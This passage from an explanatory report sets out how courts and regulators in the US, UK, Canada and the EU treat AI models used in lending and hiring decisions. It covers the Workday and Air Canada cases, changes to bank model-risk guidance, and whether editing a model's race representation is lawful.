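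*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller suggests that employers have faced little risk of being penalized. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

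In May 2026, **Colorado** replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with one that focuses on explaining decisions rather than preventing discrimination. The 2024 law would have required firms to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to carry out yearly impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

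Colorado's new AI law applies when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about a consumer. That would presumably include a recommendation that a loan officer usually follows. Firms must give notice before using the tool, keep records for three years and provide an explanation in plain language, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. The level of detail required in the explanation may depend on rules that the attorney general must adopt by the law's start date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

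Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI. An employer could still try to show that the tool did not discriminate, but would need test results to do so.

### Bank supervision and models bought from outside

Supervisors expect banks to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. From 2011 until April 2026, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for banks to validate the models they bought as well as their own, even if the vendor did not disclose its code. In that case, banks were to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models, both of which are output-only tests.

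The OCC, one of the three federal bank regulators, announced guidance that replaces SR 11-7 in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are new and changing quickly, as American Banker points out, but it applies to other kinds of AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. It therefore covers a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to score loans, but seems not to cover a language model used for the same decision, even though the language model is harder to understand.

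The regulators have promised a request for information on AI models, according to the consultancy Protiviti, so the gap may be temporary. They also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it might have given a small lender little direction anyway. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires the lender to give applicants accurate reasons, which it can hardly do without testing the model.

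The UK makes no such exception. The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, covers banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. A bank should consider a model's explainability when deciding how much scrutiny it needs. The bank should also make sure that a vendor's model has been validated to its own standards, and monitor the model's performance on its own outcomes. This is demanding for firms that buy language models, since most UK firms do not claim to understand their third-party systems in depth. But SS1/23 doesn't prescribe a method, and a bank could satisfy much of it by testing the model on matched applications and monitoring it carefully.

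Canada's Guideline E-23 applies to all federally regulated financial institutions from 1 May 2027 and explicitly covers AI. Institutions must manage the risk of models they buy as well as those they build, and the amount of explanation expected depends on the model's risk. A Canadian bank that rents a closed model for loan decisions may find it hard to justify a high-risk use on the supplier's assurances alone. Citing the guideline could help the bank in contract negotiations.

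Providers may soon have more audit results to share. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline. Audits of safety controls may not cover how a model treats loan applicants. Before relying on a result, a lender should ask what the auditor tested and on which model version.

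### A chatbot case with no technical evidence

A firm can lose a case without anyone asking how its model works. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a customer, Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

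The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, had reasonably relied on it and had paid more as a result. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

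The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Reading the model's activations could not have made the wrong answer correct, but it might have helped the airline show reasonable care. Air Canada would have had a better defence if it had checked each answer against its policies, using a probe or a language model as judge. Those checks could also have hurt its case if they had flagged the answer and nobody had acted. The decision is from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but a lender whose assistant invents a fee waiver should expect a similar argument.

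### What the plaintiffs sought in Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a much larger case, and the dispute over evidence has lasted more than a year. Derek Mobley applied for over a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He alleges that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). More than 15,000 people have since joined.

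In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs first asked for the group data that Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in its discovery order. The plaintiffs also wanted internal audit documents, records of applicants, and documents about how Workday developed its services.

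In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce the data, code and results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so the material fell under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure. The judge also held that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data. But she did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

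In 2026, the judge in the Workday case decided disputes over test material and personnel records, not model weights or activations. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, overstates what the plaintiffs sought by calling it the "guts" of Workday's AI program. Code for a bias test shows how somebody measured a model's results, and the model could be just as opaque to a person who had that code.

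Judge Lin upheld the ruling in June 2026. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday make an early appeal of a decision that allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

In the latest filings, from 10 November 2026, Workday opposed certifying classes that could include millions of applicants and asked the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined the collective. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. The court has not yet ruled, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

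In one of its arguments, Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who join a lawsuit over rejected applications will mostly have been rejected, with or without the features.

The plaintiffs could gather better evidence without examining the model's internals. They could use logs to check whether a feature scored a particular person. An expert with access to the tool could submit résumés that differ only in graduation date, testing each feature separately because two companies built the features and each employer configures them. Activations might then help explain an age gap, but the plaintiffs have not yet established that one exists.

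### Whether an edit to the race direction uses race

Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring gaps by moving every candidate to the midpoint of a model's race direction. No court appears to have ruled on whether such an edit is lawful. In the United States, a lender may not take race into account when assessing creditworthiness, and the edit requires identifying race in the activations before removing it.

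A lender could argue that the edit makes the decision less dependent on race, because it applies the same formula to everybody and gives matched applicants the same answer. The edit never records an applicant's race, and the lender does not need to collect it, because the direction can come from invented texts, as it did for Karvonen and Marks.

An applicant who loses a loan because of the edit would object. In the earlier formula, M = a + 0.1p − 2.2, an applicant with repayment ability a = 1.8 and race position p = 4.4 has a margin of 0.04 and is approved. Moving p to the midpoint of 3 lowers the margin to −0.10, and the applicant is denied. The lender would answer that an otherwise identical applicant with p = 1.8 was denied even before the edit, so the first applicant had been approved only because of race. That seems to me a strong argument about fairness, but a court would still have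 to decide whether the lender had changed a result on the basis of race.

Since 1991, a US federal statute has barred employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or otherwise altering their results, on the basis of race or sex. Whether this covers an edit inside a screening model is untested. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well. But the court also accepted that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone.

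By that reasoning, an employer is probably safer if it uses invented texts to edit the model before deployment and applies the same edit to every candidate. Its position is weaker if it looks at last month's selections and strengthens the edit until the groups' results are equal. The employer should also check what the edit does to each group. If the edit reverses which group the model favours, as Nguyen and Tan's did for university admissions, a rejected applicant could use that result in court.

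Removing names from the prompt is legally simpler because the model has less information about race and nobody has to adjust anything, but it leaves clues such as colleges and neighbourhoods in place. In the EU, Article 4a expressly allows firms to use sensitive data to correct bias as well as detect it, which suggests that lawmakers accept some corrections. The article does not specify which ones are lawful under discrimination law.

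### The legal risk of looking inside

A lender may worry that an internal audit will create evidence for a future plaintiff. The Workday ruling offers some protection, but only for tests that lawyers shape to give legal advice. Houston Harbaugh warns that routine compliance testing is unlikely to qualify, and that a company risks losing the privilege if it uses favourable results to defend itself. A lender that wants to show customers or a court that its model is fair therefore needs at least one set of tests it is willing to disclose in full.

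Regulation B also gives US lenders a privilege for self-tests. It covers voluntary tests of compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that produce new facts, provided that the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. Tests that use matched applications for invented people fit this description well. An analysis of activations from real loan files may not qualify, because the privilege excludes information that a lender could derive from its existing files. The privilege also does not cover the fact that a test took place or the method the lender used.

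Avoiding tests is risky too. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that a court or agency may infer adverse impact if they fail to keep data on it. Disparate impact claims do not depend on motive, so not knowing about the impact is no defence. In a disparate treatment case, a lender is probably in the most danger if a report shows that its model uses race and it then changes nothing for months.

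Internal findings can also look worse than they are. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote Tripathy and Buckmann's steering results to a jury without mentioning that the steering was far stronger than the effect of an ordinary name change. A lender that commissions internal tests should have the auditor record the effects of an ordinary name change and an unrelated edit in the same report, so nobody can later present the most dramatic number by itself.
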